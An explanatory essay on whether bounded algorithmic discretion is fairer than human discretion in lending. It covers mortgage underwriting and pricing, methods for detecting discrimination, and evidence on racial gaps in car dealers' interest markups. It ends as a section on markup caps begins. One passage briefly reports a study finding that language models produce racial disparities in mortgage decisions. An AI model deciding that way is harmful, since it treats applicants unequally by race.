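# Is Bounded Algorithmic Discretion Safer Than Human Discretion in Lending, Pricing and Other Consequential Decisions?

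## How a loan is decided, where discretion enters and how discrimination is measured

A lender decides whether to lend to each applicant and at what price. When the United States passed its main fair lending laws, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, people usually applied in person at a bank, and individual loan officers made both decisions. Software has since taken over much of that work. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an online platform where no person takes part in approval or pricing. Public agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes and issue fines have also shifted decisions from officials to software.

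Many people saw loan officers' freedom of judgement as a source of discrimination, and software removes some of that freedom. It also brings new choices, such as what a program should predict or maximise and which facts about a person it may use. AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that take actions such as quoting a price without approval of each step. They could bring back some of the freedom that scoring formulas took away. Whether people fare better under constrained algorithms than under human judgement therefore depends on which choices remain and who makes them. Lending is a good place to study this question because US law requires mortgage lenders to report their applications and decisions, and economists have studied those records for decades.

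### What discretion means

Lawyers and social scientists use the word "discretion" in several senses, as Hupe (2013) found in *Dimensions of Discretion*. Here it means the freedom to choose among outcomes for a case when the stated rules and facts do not settle it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows from legal theory to explain when that happens. The paper is about the people and programs that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, but its account fits loan decisions equally well. If every relevant principle favours the same answer, nobody has to choose. If an applicant has a spotless repayment record but debts that take up half her income, two principles conflict and somebody must decide which one gives way. Somebody must also choose when no principle applies to the case.

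An officer's decision to reject an applicant whom every principle favours is harder to classify. Buyl and colleagues count it as an arbitrary use of discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses their work, treats it as misreading or ignoring the text. The second description seems better for lending, because the officer has broken the rule.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the wide discretion that officials in the Dutch student grants department had before computers arrived. Officials needed it to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, but it also let them give girls smaller grants than boys, on the ground that a girl could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for college without help. *The Flaws of Policies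 Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives the usual defence of discretion, which is that public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and an official who must follow a rigid formula cannot adapt to a case that nobody foresaw.

Bounded discretion is discretion held inside limits set in advance, such as a cap, a list of permitted inputs or a fixed objective. A lender might let its officers move an interest rate by at most 50 basis points (half a percentage point). A bound can also be a budget. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) model a caseworker who must decide, over a fixed period, which cases deserve an override, meaning a departure from what the official policy or an algorithm recommends. A bound limits how far a choice can go but not its direction, so an officer who adds the full 50 basis points for one group of customers and nothing for another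 has stayed within the cap.

### One mortgage, from inquiry to contract

Most mortgages in the United States go through one of three government-related programmes. If a buyer wants to borrow $250,000 over thirty years, the lender may sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and cover investors against default. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mainly for people with small down payments and low credit scores. The Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees loans for military families.

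*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the early stages of getting a mortgage. The buyer contacts a lender or broker. A loan officer or online system then recommends a loan programme and runs a quick check on the buyer's credit score and stated income. Two choices are made before the buyer formally applies: which programme to recommend, and whether to encourage her or let her drop the idea. The official data begin with the application, so they omit buyers who give up at this point.

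Next the buyer submits the application, with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer does not make the final credit decision but can do a lot to shape the file that others use to make it. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that US financial regulators wrote for their examiners, illustrates this with two couples who apply for similar car loans. Both have a damaging entry on their credit report. The lender discusses the entry with the white couple, learns that a court had vacated the judgment behind it, and grants the loan. It refuses the minority couple without asking about theirs. Lenders do not have to give such help, but if they do, they must give it without regard to race.

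The lender then needs an estimate of risk. Staff usually enter the recorded facts into an automated underwriting system, which is software that recommends approving a loan or referring it to a person. Fannie Mae's system is called Desktop Underwriter. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), it estimates the probability of serious delinquency from the borrower's equity, credit history, liquid reserves, income and other factors. Fannie Mae says no single factor determines the recommendation, but several high-risk factors without enough to offset them may change an "Approve/Eligible" to an "Approve/Ineligible" or a "Refer with Caution". The software is not allowed to use race or a stand-in for it, such as neighbourhood. Its developers chose the factors and the weight of each. The lender chooses whether to use it, since Fannie Mae also accepts loans underwritten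 by hand.

The lender still decides whether to approve the loan. Its underwriters check that the documents support the application, and they can refuse a loan that the software would pass. Many lenders also impose overlays, which are stricter credit standards than the software's. Managers set an overlay once for all applicants, whereas an underwriter who doubts a pay stub is making a judgement about one person. Under the interagency procedures, examiners are to look hardest at applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because "close cases" leave the most room for discretion.

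*Paying Too Much?* (Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo, 2024) traces how the price is built up from a base and several additions. The lender's pricing desk issues a rate sheet at least once a day. For each kind of loan and borrower, the sheet lists many combinations of an interest rate and "points". One point is an upfront payment of 1% of the loan, or $2,500 for this buyer. She can pay points to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate and receive money towards her costs. The combinations depend on what investors will pay for the loan. In Fannie Mae's example, on a particular day it would pay exactly $100,000 for a $100,000 loan at 4% interest, the "par" rate, and more for the same loan at 4.25%. The sheet also includes the guarantee fee that covers default and a margin for the lender. The lender is free to set this margin and may vary it with the demand for loans.

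The loan officer's pay and any exception the lender grants, for instance to match a rival's offer, can affect the price between the rate sheet and the contract. Since 2011, US rules have barred lenders from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate, but the lender still gains when a customer accepts a higher rate. The buyer can then lock the rate, which binds the lender for a set period as long as the recorded facts stay the same. The lender may still reject the application, for example if the house appraises for less than expected.

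These steps involve two kinds of pricing. Risk-based pricing means charging according to the expected cost of default, as the guarantee fee does. Demand-based pricing means charging according to what the customer is likely to accept, whatever the risk. A margin or an exception can be based on demand even if no one records that. In car lending, the lender quotes a buy rate, the lowest risk-based rate at which it will take the loan, and the dealer may add a margin called a dealer markup.

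### Where the choice goes when software decides

Suppose a lender replaces its underwriters with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default and approves everyone below a cutoff. Employees can no longer favour one applicant over another at that step, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. If the model estimates four applicants' risks at 2%, 6%, 8% and 9%, all four get loans with a cutoff of 10%, but only the first two do with a cutoff of 7%. Repayment data cannot determine the cutoff, because the choice depends on how much loss the lender will accept in return for more business.

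The inputs and the objective involve similar choices. A model that takes account of savings will rank some applicants differently from one that ignores them. A model trained to predict default supports risk-based pricing, whereas one trained to maximise profit will also learn which customers accept a high quote, so its prices will depend partly on willingness to pay. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse and Pence, 2020) adds the choice of training data, since a model trained on biased or unrepresentative past decisions can reproduce their bias.

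In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe the same shift in large Dutch agencies, where discretion moved from the officials who handled cases to programmers and data analysts who never deal with individual cases. Officials kept some discretion. In 2014 a computer made 77% of the decisions on child benefit, and civil servants made the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case was cross-border and the databases lacked the necessary information. In some agencies, officials could also influence a result through the information they entered. A loan officer who helps one couple but not another to correct a credit report has this kind of influence, however strict the model is.

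A fixed objective and a list of permitted inputs limit what can happen in each case, but whoever sets them holds the discretion that the loan officer has lost. Their choices also affect more people. Buyl and colleagues contrast judges, whose precedents build up case by case and leave time for correction, with models, whose way of resolving a conflict applies at once to millions of interactions. In lending, a badly chosen input affects every applicant, not just those who deal with one prejudiced loan officer, though an auditor can also find and remove that single input.

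### Kinds of discrimination

Economists classify discrimination by its motive. Taste-based discrimination is worse treatment that comes from prejudice, even at a cost to the decision-maker. For example, a banker who turns away a good customer because he dislikes her race forgoes the profit. Gary Becker, who set out the theory in 1957, argued that competition would drive prejudiced firms out of the market, since unprejudiced rivals would take the customers and the profit. Morse and Pence point out that prejudice can survive where competition is weak or the forgone profit is small, and that it is most likely to appear where decision-makers have discretion.

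Statistical discrimination is the use of group membership to estimate facts about a person that the decision-maker can't observe. It doesn't require dislike of the group. For example, a lender who doesn't know whether an applicant's family could help her in a bad month might assume the average for her group. Because the practice can raise profits, there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate it. Morse and Pence use the term more broadly, for any use of variables correlated with a protected group to infer something hidden. They note that the hidden thing need not be credit risk; a firm may instead want to know which customers will shop around.

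US law classifies discrimination by the lender's conduct. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion. The interagency procedures give the example of a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30. Proof does not require prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate, so a lender who uses race only to predict default still breaks the law. Using a close substitute for a protected characteristic also counts, and Morse and Pence mention grey hair for age and selected postcodes for race. Redlining, in which a lender withholds credit or offers worse terms because of who lives in an area, is also disparate treatment.

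Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient business justification. The regulators' example is a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000. The rule does not refer to race, but it may disproportionately exclude minority applicants because of their incomes or the house prices where they live. The lender may defend the rule by showing a business need for it, but can still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm. It is not entirely clear what counts as a business need. The interagency procedures list cost and profitability among the factors that may be relevant, but Coots and colleagues reviewed court decisions on lending and found that judges have accepted only creditworthiness. A later section covers the current state of US law.

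Economists and courts classify discrimination differently. Suppose a pricing model charges more to customers who seldom compare offers, and Black customers are more likely to be in that group. The firm makes more money this way, never records anyone's race and is not prejudiced, so a test for prejudice alone would miss the practice. An economist might call this statistical discrimination. A court could find a disparate impact under the case law that Coots and colleagues and Morse and Pence cite, because willingness to pay is not creditworthiness.

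### Regression with controls

The simplest comparison is between groups' approval rates or average prices. It cannot separate discrimination from differences in risk, so researchers usually run a regression to estimate the remaining gap between applicants with the same credit score, debts, down payment and other recorded facts.

The method fails when the lender uses information that the researcher doesn't have. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who has three months of payments in savings and refuses everyone else. Among applicants with identical credit scores and incomes, 80% of group A and 60% of group B have the savings. A researcher without data on savings will find that group B is 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan, and may call this discrimination, although the lender applied the same rule to everyone. An omitted factor can also hide a real difference in treatment.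 Coots and colleagues observe that online lenders make the problem worse because their models may use thousands of proprietary variables.

Controlling for more variables can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives redlining as an example. If a lender avoids Black neighbourhoods and a researcher compares only people within the same neighbourhood, the racial gap disappears from the results because the researcher has controlled for the means of exclusion. A similar problem arises with any model that does not use race as an input. A regression that controls for all the model's inputs must show that race has no effect of its own on the decision. That result is correct for disparate treatment, but it does not establish whether the inputs disadvantage a group for reasons unrelated to risk.

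### The outcome test and the trouble with averages

Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how decisions turned out across groups. If a bank demands more of minority applicants, the ones it accepts will be unusually good risks, and their loans will be repaid more reliably or earn more than other loans. A major advantage of the test is that the researcher doesn't need to know everything the lender knew.

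The weakness is the use of averages. Discrimination, in Becker's sense, concerns the standard an applicant must meet. A group's default rate is an average over everyone who met that standard, including those who met it easily. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves every applicant whose chance of default is below 10%. Group A's approved applicants have risks of 2% and 8%, and group B's have 6% and 9%.

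| Group and cutoff | Risks of those approved | Expected default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff 10% | 2%, 8% | 5% |
| B, cutoff 10% | 6%, 9% | 7.5% |
| B, if its cutoff were 7% | 6% | 6% |

With the same cutoff for both groups, group A defaults less often, so a naive outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender held group A to a higher standard. The error is more troubling in the last row, where the lender discriminates against group B by refusing members whose default risk is above 7%. Group B's default rate falls only to 6%, still higher than group A's 5%. The test therefore still suggests that the lender favours group B, even though the lender rejects a group B applicant with a 9% risk whom it would have accepted from group A.

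Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average includes people well past the threshold, not just those for whom the decision could have gone either way. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical case in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. The usual measures, search rates and hit rates, both suggest bias against red drivers, but the same figures could result from bias against either group. Officers might search red drivers when they judge the chance of contraband to be at least 30% and blue drivers only at 35%, which is bias against red drivers, or they might use thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which is bias against blue drivers. The two situations differ in how widely suspicion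 is spread among blue drivers, which cannot be worked out from the search and hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the spread together, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of the spread.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a test that combines approval rates with repayment rates among those approved. Write R for the lender's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, and t for the lowest R at which it lends to a given group; discrimination means that t differs between groups. Gaebler and Goel prove that if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, its t must be higher, provided that the share of applicants who belong to that group changes in only one direction as R increases. This condition can fail when lenders find it much easier to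 tell good risks from bad in one group than in the other. In an example they construct, the lender applies a 50% threshold to everyone, but the blue group has fewer approvals (38% against 50%) and better repayment (67% against 62%), so the test would wrongly report discrimination. In loan, bar exam, bail and police data, they found that the condition held approximately. The test also gives no verdict when the group with the lower approval rate has the lower repayment rate too, as in the last row of the table, where group B has fewer approvals and more defaults although the lender is discriminating.

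When a lender sets an individual price for each loan, comparing profits is a better test for discrimination than comparing defaults. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, defaulters repay nothing, and the lender wants an expected return of 5% on every loan. It must charge 7.1% interest to a borrower with a 2% risk of default, 11.7% at 6%, 14.1% at 8% and 15.4% at 9%. Groups A and B still default at different rates, but each group's loans return 5%. If the lender then adds one percentage point to the interest rate on every group B loan, the return on group B rises to about 5.9%, so the discrimination is visible in the profits. Coots and colleagues built their audit on this logic, which assumes that lenders compete and care only about expected returns, not risk itself. A lender that demands a higher return on riskier loans will earn more from the riskier group even if it applies the same standard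 to everyone, so comparing profits again runs into the problem of inframarginality.

Outcome tests are also harder to apply to mortgages because researchers seldom have data on the profit from each loan and have used defaults instead. A default may cost the lender little if the government guarantees the loan, and profit also depends on early repayment, whose speed differs between racial groups. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo also note that outcome tests are designed to detect taste-based discrimination. A mortgage lender that broke the law by using race as an accurate predictor would still pass if it priced every loan to the same expected return.

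### Paired audits

An experimenter can avoid the missing-variable problem by creating the cases. A paired audit submits cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership, so any systematic difference in the replies must come from the cue. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, used names as the cue in job applications. Andrew Hanson and colleagues later used the method to test mortgage lenders by correspondence. With software, an experimenter can run the same file many times. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises a study of language models in which researchers varied the race and credit score on real loan applications.

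The audit detects disparate treatment but cannot show whether it comes from prejudice or from statistical discrimination. A first name may suggest income or education as well as race, in which case the experimenter has changed more than one thing. With human lenders, the method can test only early stages, such as inquiries, because an invented buyer cannot produce tax returns or sign a contract. The audit cannot detect disparate impact, because two files with the same small loan will both be refused under the $60,000 rule.

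### Loans on which someone else bears the risk

A fourth approach uses a setting where credit risk cannot explain differences in price. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, that company takes on the loss from default and charges for it through a guarantee fee and upfront adjustments based on listed features of the borrower and the loan. Once a researcher accounts for those charges, two borrowers who look the same to the guarantor should cost the lender the same. If one of them pays more, Morse and Pence reason, the cause must be competition or lenders' guesses about who shops around, rather than an unseen difference in creditworthiness.

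In practice the lender keeps some of the risk. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo explain that it may have to take a loan back if the guarantor finds a fault in it, or may face a lawsuit, so lenders who fear this have reason to care about default even on a guaranteed loan. Early repayment also affects a loan's value, because investors pay according to how long they expect the borrower to keep it. Interest rates alone don't show whether a loan is expensive or the borrower simply paid fewer points. *Paying Too Much?* equates 55 basis points of interest on a $250,000 loan with about $6,250 upfront, or two and a half points, so two borrowers whose rates differ by that much may have equally good deals.

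### Race inferred from a name and an address

Every test except the paired audit requires the researcher to know who belongs to which group. Mortgage lenders must record race and ethnicity. The law forbids lenders to ask about them for most other consumer loans, so auditors have to infer them. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it using the applicant's address and where members of each race live.

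Suppose that 60% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in her neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that she is Black is 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 73%. This assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. The auditor can then label her Black, the more likely race, or count her as 0.73 of a Black borrower and 0.27 of a White one. Coots and colleagues use the probabilities as weights in their main analysis and repeat it with single labels as a check. They estimate gender from first names.

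Either way, each group's average includes some of the other group's loans, which tends to shrink the measured gap. Suppose Black borrowers pay 20 basis points more than White borrowers, 73% of the people labelled Black are Black, and 10% of those labelled White are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to price, the people labelled Black pay on average 14.6 basis points more than borrowers who are actually White, and the people labelled White pay 2 basis points more. The auditor measures a gap of 12.6 basis points instead of 20.

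The labelling errors may well be related to price. A Black borrower in a mostly White neighbourhood is especially likely to be mislabelled. If such borrowers have higher incomes or better offers, the Black borrowers who are labelled correctly will tend to be those who pay more, and the measured gap can exceed the true one. A larger sample doesn't correct an overestimate or underestimate caused by wrong labels. To find out whether an estimate is too high or too low, an auditor needs at least some borrowers whose race is known from another source.

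## Car dealers' freedom to mark up interest rates

About 80% of car loans in the United States are indirect, meaning the dealer arranges the loan and a bank or other lender supplies the money. These loans are unusually good evidence about discretion because researchers can compare the part of the interest rate set by a formula with the part chosen by the dealer within the same loan.

### How the dealer sets the rate

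The buyer agrees on a car and then sees the dealership's finance manager, who takes a credit application and sends it to one or more lenders. Each lender's model puts the buyer in a credit tier and produces a buy rate. The lender tells this rate to the dealer but not to the buyer. The dealer adds a markup and quotes the buyer only the combined rate. Once the buyer signs, the lender takes over the contract and usually gives the dealer 70% to 75% of the extra interest. *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (Lanning, 2023, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago) reports that lenders typically cap the markup at 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

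Suppose a buyer borrows $30,000 over 60 months and the buy rate is 6%, which would make her payment about $580 a month. If the dealer quotes her 8%, the only rate she sees, she pays about $608. The difference comes to about $1,700 over the loan. If the dealer and lender split it 70:30, the dealer gets roughly $1,200 and the lender $500.

The 6% buy rate already includes the lender's charge for her risk of default. If Black borrowers paid more only because they were riskier, the difference should appear in the buy rate. A difference in the markup needs another explanation, because the dealer does not bear the loss when a borrower defaults. Cohen (2006), in *Imperfect Competition in Auto Lending*, explains that the lender takes on that risk as soon as the buyer signs. The dealer risks little beyond its commission, which it may lose if the loan ends within the first three or four payments.

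Dealers can sometimes raise both parts of the rate. Nissan's finance company capped markups at 3 points for most credit tiers but at 5 points for the middle tier. Cohen found that dealers moved some customers who qualified for a better tier down to the middle one and then charged them markups of more than 3 points. These customers paid a higher buy rate as well as a higher markup. This happened to 4.0% of Black customers and 2.3% of White customers.

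Competition between lenders does little to hold markups down, because lenders compete for dealers rather than for borrowers. In 1992 Nissan's finance company replaced markups with a fixed payment formula, and dealers promptly took much of their business to other lenders.

### The records from the class actions

From 1998, borrowers brought class actions against most of the large US car lenders, arguing that the lenders' markup policies had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic customers. Cohen was an expert witness for the plaintiffs. Court orders gave him access to more than 20 million customer records from 1993 to 2004. The plaintiffs' side identified many customers' race by matching customer records to driving licence records from 14 states. The results were similar for five lenders, all finance arms of car makers.

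| Lender and period | Charged a markup: Black, White | Average markup: Black, White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 1993–2000 | 71.8%, 46.7% | $970, $462 | $508 |
| General Motors, 1999–2003 | 53.4%, 28.2% | $656, $244 | $412 |
| Primus (a Ford subsidiary), 2001–04 | 61.8%, 41.1% | $862, $475 | $387 |
| Ford, 1994–2003 | 48.5%, 30.9% | $684, $337 | $347 |
| Honda, 1999–2003 | 43.3%, 22.2% | $557, $227 | $330 |

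The averages include people who paid no markup, and they don't show how unevenly markups were distributed. At General Motors' finance company, 5% of customers paid 42% of all markup dollars. Before August 2001 the company set no cap of its own, and one customer with a buy rate of 9.25% was charged a markup of 14.75 points, or $26,288. People in the industry called such deals "home runs". Black customers made up 11.6% of the Ford customers whose race Cohen knew, but 38% of the 500 who paid the largest markups. The Black customer with the largest markup at Ford was in the top credit tier and owed $7,391 in interest at the buy rate plus $15,390 in markup.

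### Lanning's test of three explanations

Lanning used supervisory records from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on more than 7 million indirect loans that lenders booked between 2008 and 2013. The records did not include race, so he inferred it from surnames and addresses. In raw averages, Black borrowers paid 0.213 percentage points more in markup than White borrowers, Hispanic borrowers paid 0.183 points more, and Asian borrowers paid 0.105 points more. Lanning also found that the racial differences in the interest people paid came almost entirely from markups rather than buy rates.

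A gap of 21 basis points would cost the buyer in the example only about $180 over five years, but few people paid close to the average markup. The most common markup was zero for White borrowers and the usual maximum of 2 points for Black borrowers. Most of the harm therefore fell on people who paid the full $1,700 when they might have paid nothing.

Lanning doubts that weaker bargaining explains the gap, because Black and White customers paid almost the same price for the same model of car in the same area. He then tested three economic theories, including a version of statistical discrimination in which dealers assume that Black buyers have less experience of credit and therefore give less weight to an individual Black buyer's high credit score. His *ProfitWise News and Views* article reports no sign that dealers read such signals differently by race. Dealers could still pass this test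 while practicing another form of statistical discrimination, such as assuming that Black buyers are less likely to compare loans and adding the same amount to their interest rates whatever their credit scores.

The second theory, which economists call search discrimination, partly covers that case. An unprejudiced dealer might charge a Black buyer more because she is likely to get an equally bad offer elsewhere. If so, Black borrowers should pay higher markups where their alternatives are worse, but Lanning found no such pattern.

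Lanning's third test was for prejudice. Becker's theory implies that average prejudice matters less than prejudice at the dealers where Black people buy, since they can avoid the most hostile ones. If 10% of a state's residents are Black, the relevant level is roughly that of a person at the tenth percentile of prejudice. Lanning estimated these levels from a national survey of attitudes. Racial gaps in markup followed prejudice at the relevant percentile rather than the state's average, as the theory predicts. A general difference between more and less prejudiced states would not produce this pattern.

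This is good evidence for prejudice, though the estimated effect looks too large. Lanning calculates that a one-standard-deviation rise in prejudice at the margin adds 0.98 points to a Black borrower's markup. But the Black–White gap ranges only from 0.40 points in the region around Alabama and Tennessee to minus 0.12 on the Pacific coast, where Black borrowers paid less than White borrowers. States also differ in ways an attitude survey does not measure, so the evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence that markups differ by race.

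### The industry's objections

*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014) analysed 8.2 million contracts from 2012 and 2013 for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), the lenders' trade body. Excluding promotional loans, on which dealers generally cannot add a markup, it found that Black buyers paid 16.9 basis points more than White buyers, Hispanic buyers 9.4 more and Asian buyers 13.4 more. The raw gap for Black buyers in this industry study is not far below Lanning's. AFSA's reply to Lanning, *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans*, makes the two studies look much further apart because it gives his gaps as 2.1, 1.8 and 1.1 percentage points, ten times their true size. An average gap of 2.1 points would be impossible if nearly all markups were between zero and 2 points.

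The main objection is that raw gaps compare different kinds of buyer. When Baines and Courchane controlled for credit tier, metropolitan area, loan length and whether the car was new, the gaps fell to between 6 and 9 basis points, or less than $1 a month on the average loan in their study. In *Are Dealer Rate Spreads Evidence of Discrimination?*, Noonan, a lawyer who advises lenders, calls missing controls the biggest weakness of Lanning's research and says that Lanning controlled only for characteristics such as race. That is true of Lanning's headline gaps, but he also checked whether credit score, loan amount, type of car and trade-ins could explain them, and concluded that they could not.

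Controlling for credit tier alone cut Baines and Courchane's estimate of the gap for Black buyers from 16.9 to 5.4 basis points, while controlling for state alone raised it to 20.9 and controlling for metropolitan area raised it to 19.8. But the buy rate already includes the charge for credit risk. Baines and Courchane defend the credit tier control partly by arguing that people with lower scores have fewer competing offers. That explains why a dealer can charge these buyers more, but it doesn't show that they cost the dealer more. Controlling for credit tier therefore suits a test for disparate treatment but can hide a disparate impact.

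Baines and Courchane also ran their analysis without the loans that carried no markup, which reduced the gap for Black buyers to 5.2 basis points with controls. They reason that a zero markup may mean the buyer had a rival offer, which the Justice Department accepts as a legitimate ground for a discount. But dealers also choose whom to charge no markup, so excluding these loans can hide a disparity. Suppose 50% of White buyers and 30% of Black buyers pay no markup, and everyone else pays 2 points. White buyers pay 1 point on average and Black buyers pay 1.4. Without the zero-markup loans, this gap of 40 basis points disappears because everyone left pays 2 points. Baines and Courchane calculated that differences in how often buyers paid no markup accounted for 54% of the raw gap for Black buyers.

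Noonan argues that dealers deserve more for difficult applications, which can take hours of work and still end without a sale. Cohen could check whether this explained the racial gap because Nissan recorded how often a dealer had gone back to the lender to get a loan approved. When the dealer never had to go back, Black buyers still paid an average of $943 in markup and White buyers $425. Among Honda loans that were open to markup and went through one of the company's fast approval programmes, the averages were $709 and $451. Early repayment did not explain the gap either, because Black customers with open Honda loans had made about as many payments as White customers with loans of the same length.

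Both AFSA and Noonan distrust inferred race. The inference is imprecise, but AFSA's test probably exaggerates the problem. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* reports that the study checked the method against mortgage borrowers, whose race lenders record. Black people are under-represented among mortgage borrowers, so a method based on the general population will label too many borrowers Black. Car ownership is far more even across racial groups, though Noonan rightly says that the rates are not identical.

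Cohen's licence records are more useful here because they do not depend on the inference. In Tennessee, where the records identified almost 88% of Honda's customers, Black customers paid an average of $515 and White customers $240. The records over-represented states with high markups, and when Cohen reweighted the Nissan sample to match all Nissan customers, the gap fell from $508 to $450. The records show that a gap existed, but they cover earlier years than Lanning's data and cannot confirm the size of the gap he found.

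A stronger objection is that differences between dealers can create a racial gap in markups even if each dealer charges all its customers the same. Baines and Courchane imagine a lender that buys loans from two dealers. The city dealer adds 200 basis points to every loan, and the suburban dealer adds 150. Each sells 100 cars. Forty of the city dealer's customers and 10 of the suburban dealer's are Black, and the rest are White. Across the lender's loans, Black customers pay an average markup of 190 basis points and White customers pay 170.

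Noonan says she often sees dealers who charge nearly everyone the same markup. Evidence at the Primus trial indicated otherwise, but Cohen's figures suggest that part of the racial gap depends on which dealer people use. In Maryland, Black customers of Nissan's finance company paid $792 more than White customers. Black customers tended to have larger and longer loans, on which the same markup costs more dollars, and accounting for this reduced the gap to $645. Adding the dealer, buy rate, credit tier and several other variables reduced it to $246, and the dealer accounted for much of this drop. That still left a substantial gap between similar Black and White customers of the same dealer.

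Finally, the industry argues that people negotiate over a whole deal, so a buyer with a high markup may have paid less for the car. If dealers offset markups with lower prices, markups should be highest where dealers made the least on the car. Cohen found the opposite in Honda's records. Where the dealer made up to $1,000 on the car, Black customers paid an average markup of $387 and White customers $128. Where the dealer made more than $5,000, they paid $1,295 and $758. Lanning's finding that Black and White customers paid nearly equal prices for the same car is also evidence against an offsetting discount. Dealers could still have given a discount through a generous trade-in price, although Cohen looked only at buyers who had financed at least three-quarters of the price, which limits the size of any trade-in.

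AFSA is right that Lanning's loans are old and cover a severe recession. His figures describe how dealers used this freedom then, and markups today could be higher or lower.

### An experiment with car prices

A decade before Cohen's paper, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) reported a paired audit of car dealers. Pairs of testers visited 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area and bargained for the same model of car, usually within a few days of each other. One tester in each pair was a White man, and the other was a White woman, a Black woman or a Black man. All were 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of higher education, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. The testers did not know the study was about discrimination.

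The testers followed a script. They told the dealer they could arrange a loan elsewhere, waited for an offer, and replied with an estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships, they then raised their bids halfway to each new offer from the dealer, and at others they raised them by a fixed fraction of the gap to the sticker price. The test ended when the dealer accepted a bid or refused to keep bargaining.

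The final offers to White men would have given the dealer an average profit of $564. Offers averaged $1,100 higher for Black men, $410 higher for Black women and $92 higher for White women, though the $92 difference could easily be due to chance. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the White man was better than the last offer to the other tester, which came after an average of 45 minutes of bargaining.

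Only five Black men took part, so their individual traits could have affected the size of the gap for Black men, though Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that individual testers mattered. The order of the groups is less certain, because in a smaller Chicago test described in *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres 1995), dealers asked Black women for the highest prices.

Ayres and Siegelman concluded that their audit data did not strongly support any single theory of why dealers behaved this way. Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with Black salesmen, which suggests that prejudice among White owners or salesmen was not the whole cause, but the sample included only nine Black-owned dealerships. Ayres and Siegelman thought that dealers might be using race and sex to guess how much a customer would pay.

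### What gave dealers so much room

Ayres and Siegelman found large racial gaps in the prices that dealers in one city quoted for cars, whereas Lanning later found almost none in the prices that buyers across the country paid. The two studies measured different things, so they can both be right. The information available to buyers may also have made a difference. Cohen points out that anyone can look up a fair price for a car in a published guide, but the fair interest rate depends on the borrower's credit record and the details of the loan. Dealers do not have to disclose the markup, and buyers who do not know about it are unlikely to bargain over it. Lanning reports that many lenders discourage dealers from disclosing it.

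Dealers also earn more when the buyer pays more. One dealer testified that markups provided 20% of his income. A finance manager who finds a cheaper loan can pass the saving to the customer, or leave the customer's rate unchanged and keep most of the difference. A former manager told the court that dealers usually presented themselves as an ally who was searching many lenders for the best rate, to stop the customer from arranging a loan elsewhere.

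That approach works well with people who don't shop around much for credit. Most buyers borrow at the dealership, and *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* (Grunewald, Lanning et al., 2020) found that many respond less to finance charges than to the price of the car.

The records did not include reasons for markups either. A Texas dealer testified at the Primus trial that his markups had nothing to do with the borrower's credit, the time spent on the loan or the make of car. Grunewald and colleagues report in a 2023 version of their paper that lenders' information predicts the markup very poorly. Baines and Courchane acknowledge that lenders do not receive the facts that could justify a lower markup, such as a rival offer. If one customer paid no markup and another paid 2 percentage points, the lender therefore could not tell whether the first had brought a better quote or the dealer had preferred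 her.

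## What happened when dealers' markups were capped, policed or banned

A lender that cannot tell why a dealer charged one customer more than another can still limit the extra charge, check it for racial patterns or stop paying dealers for it. US lenders and regulators have tried all three since the class actions, and Britain has banned such payments.

### Caps

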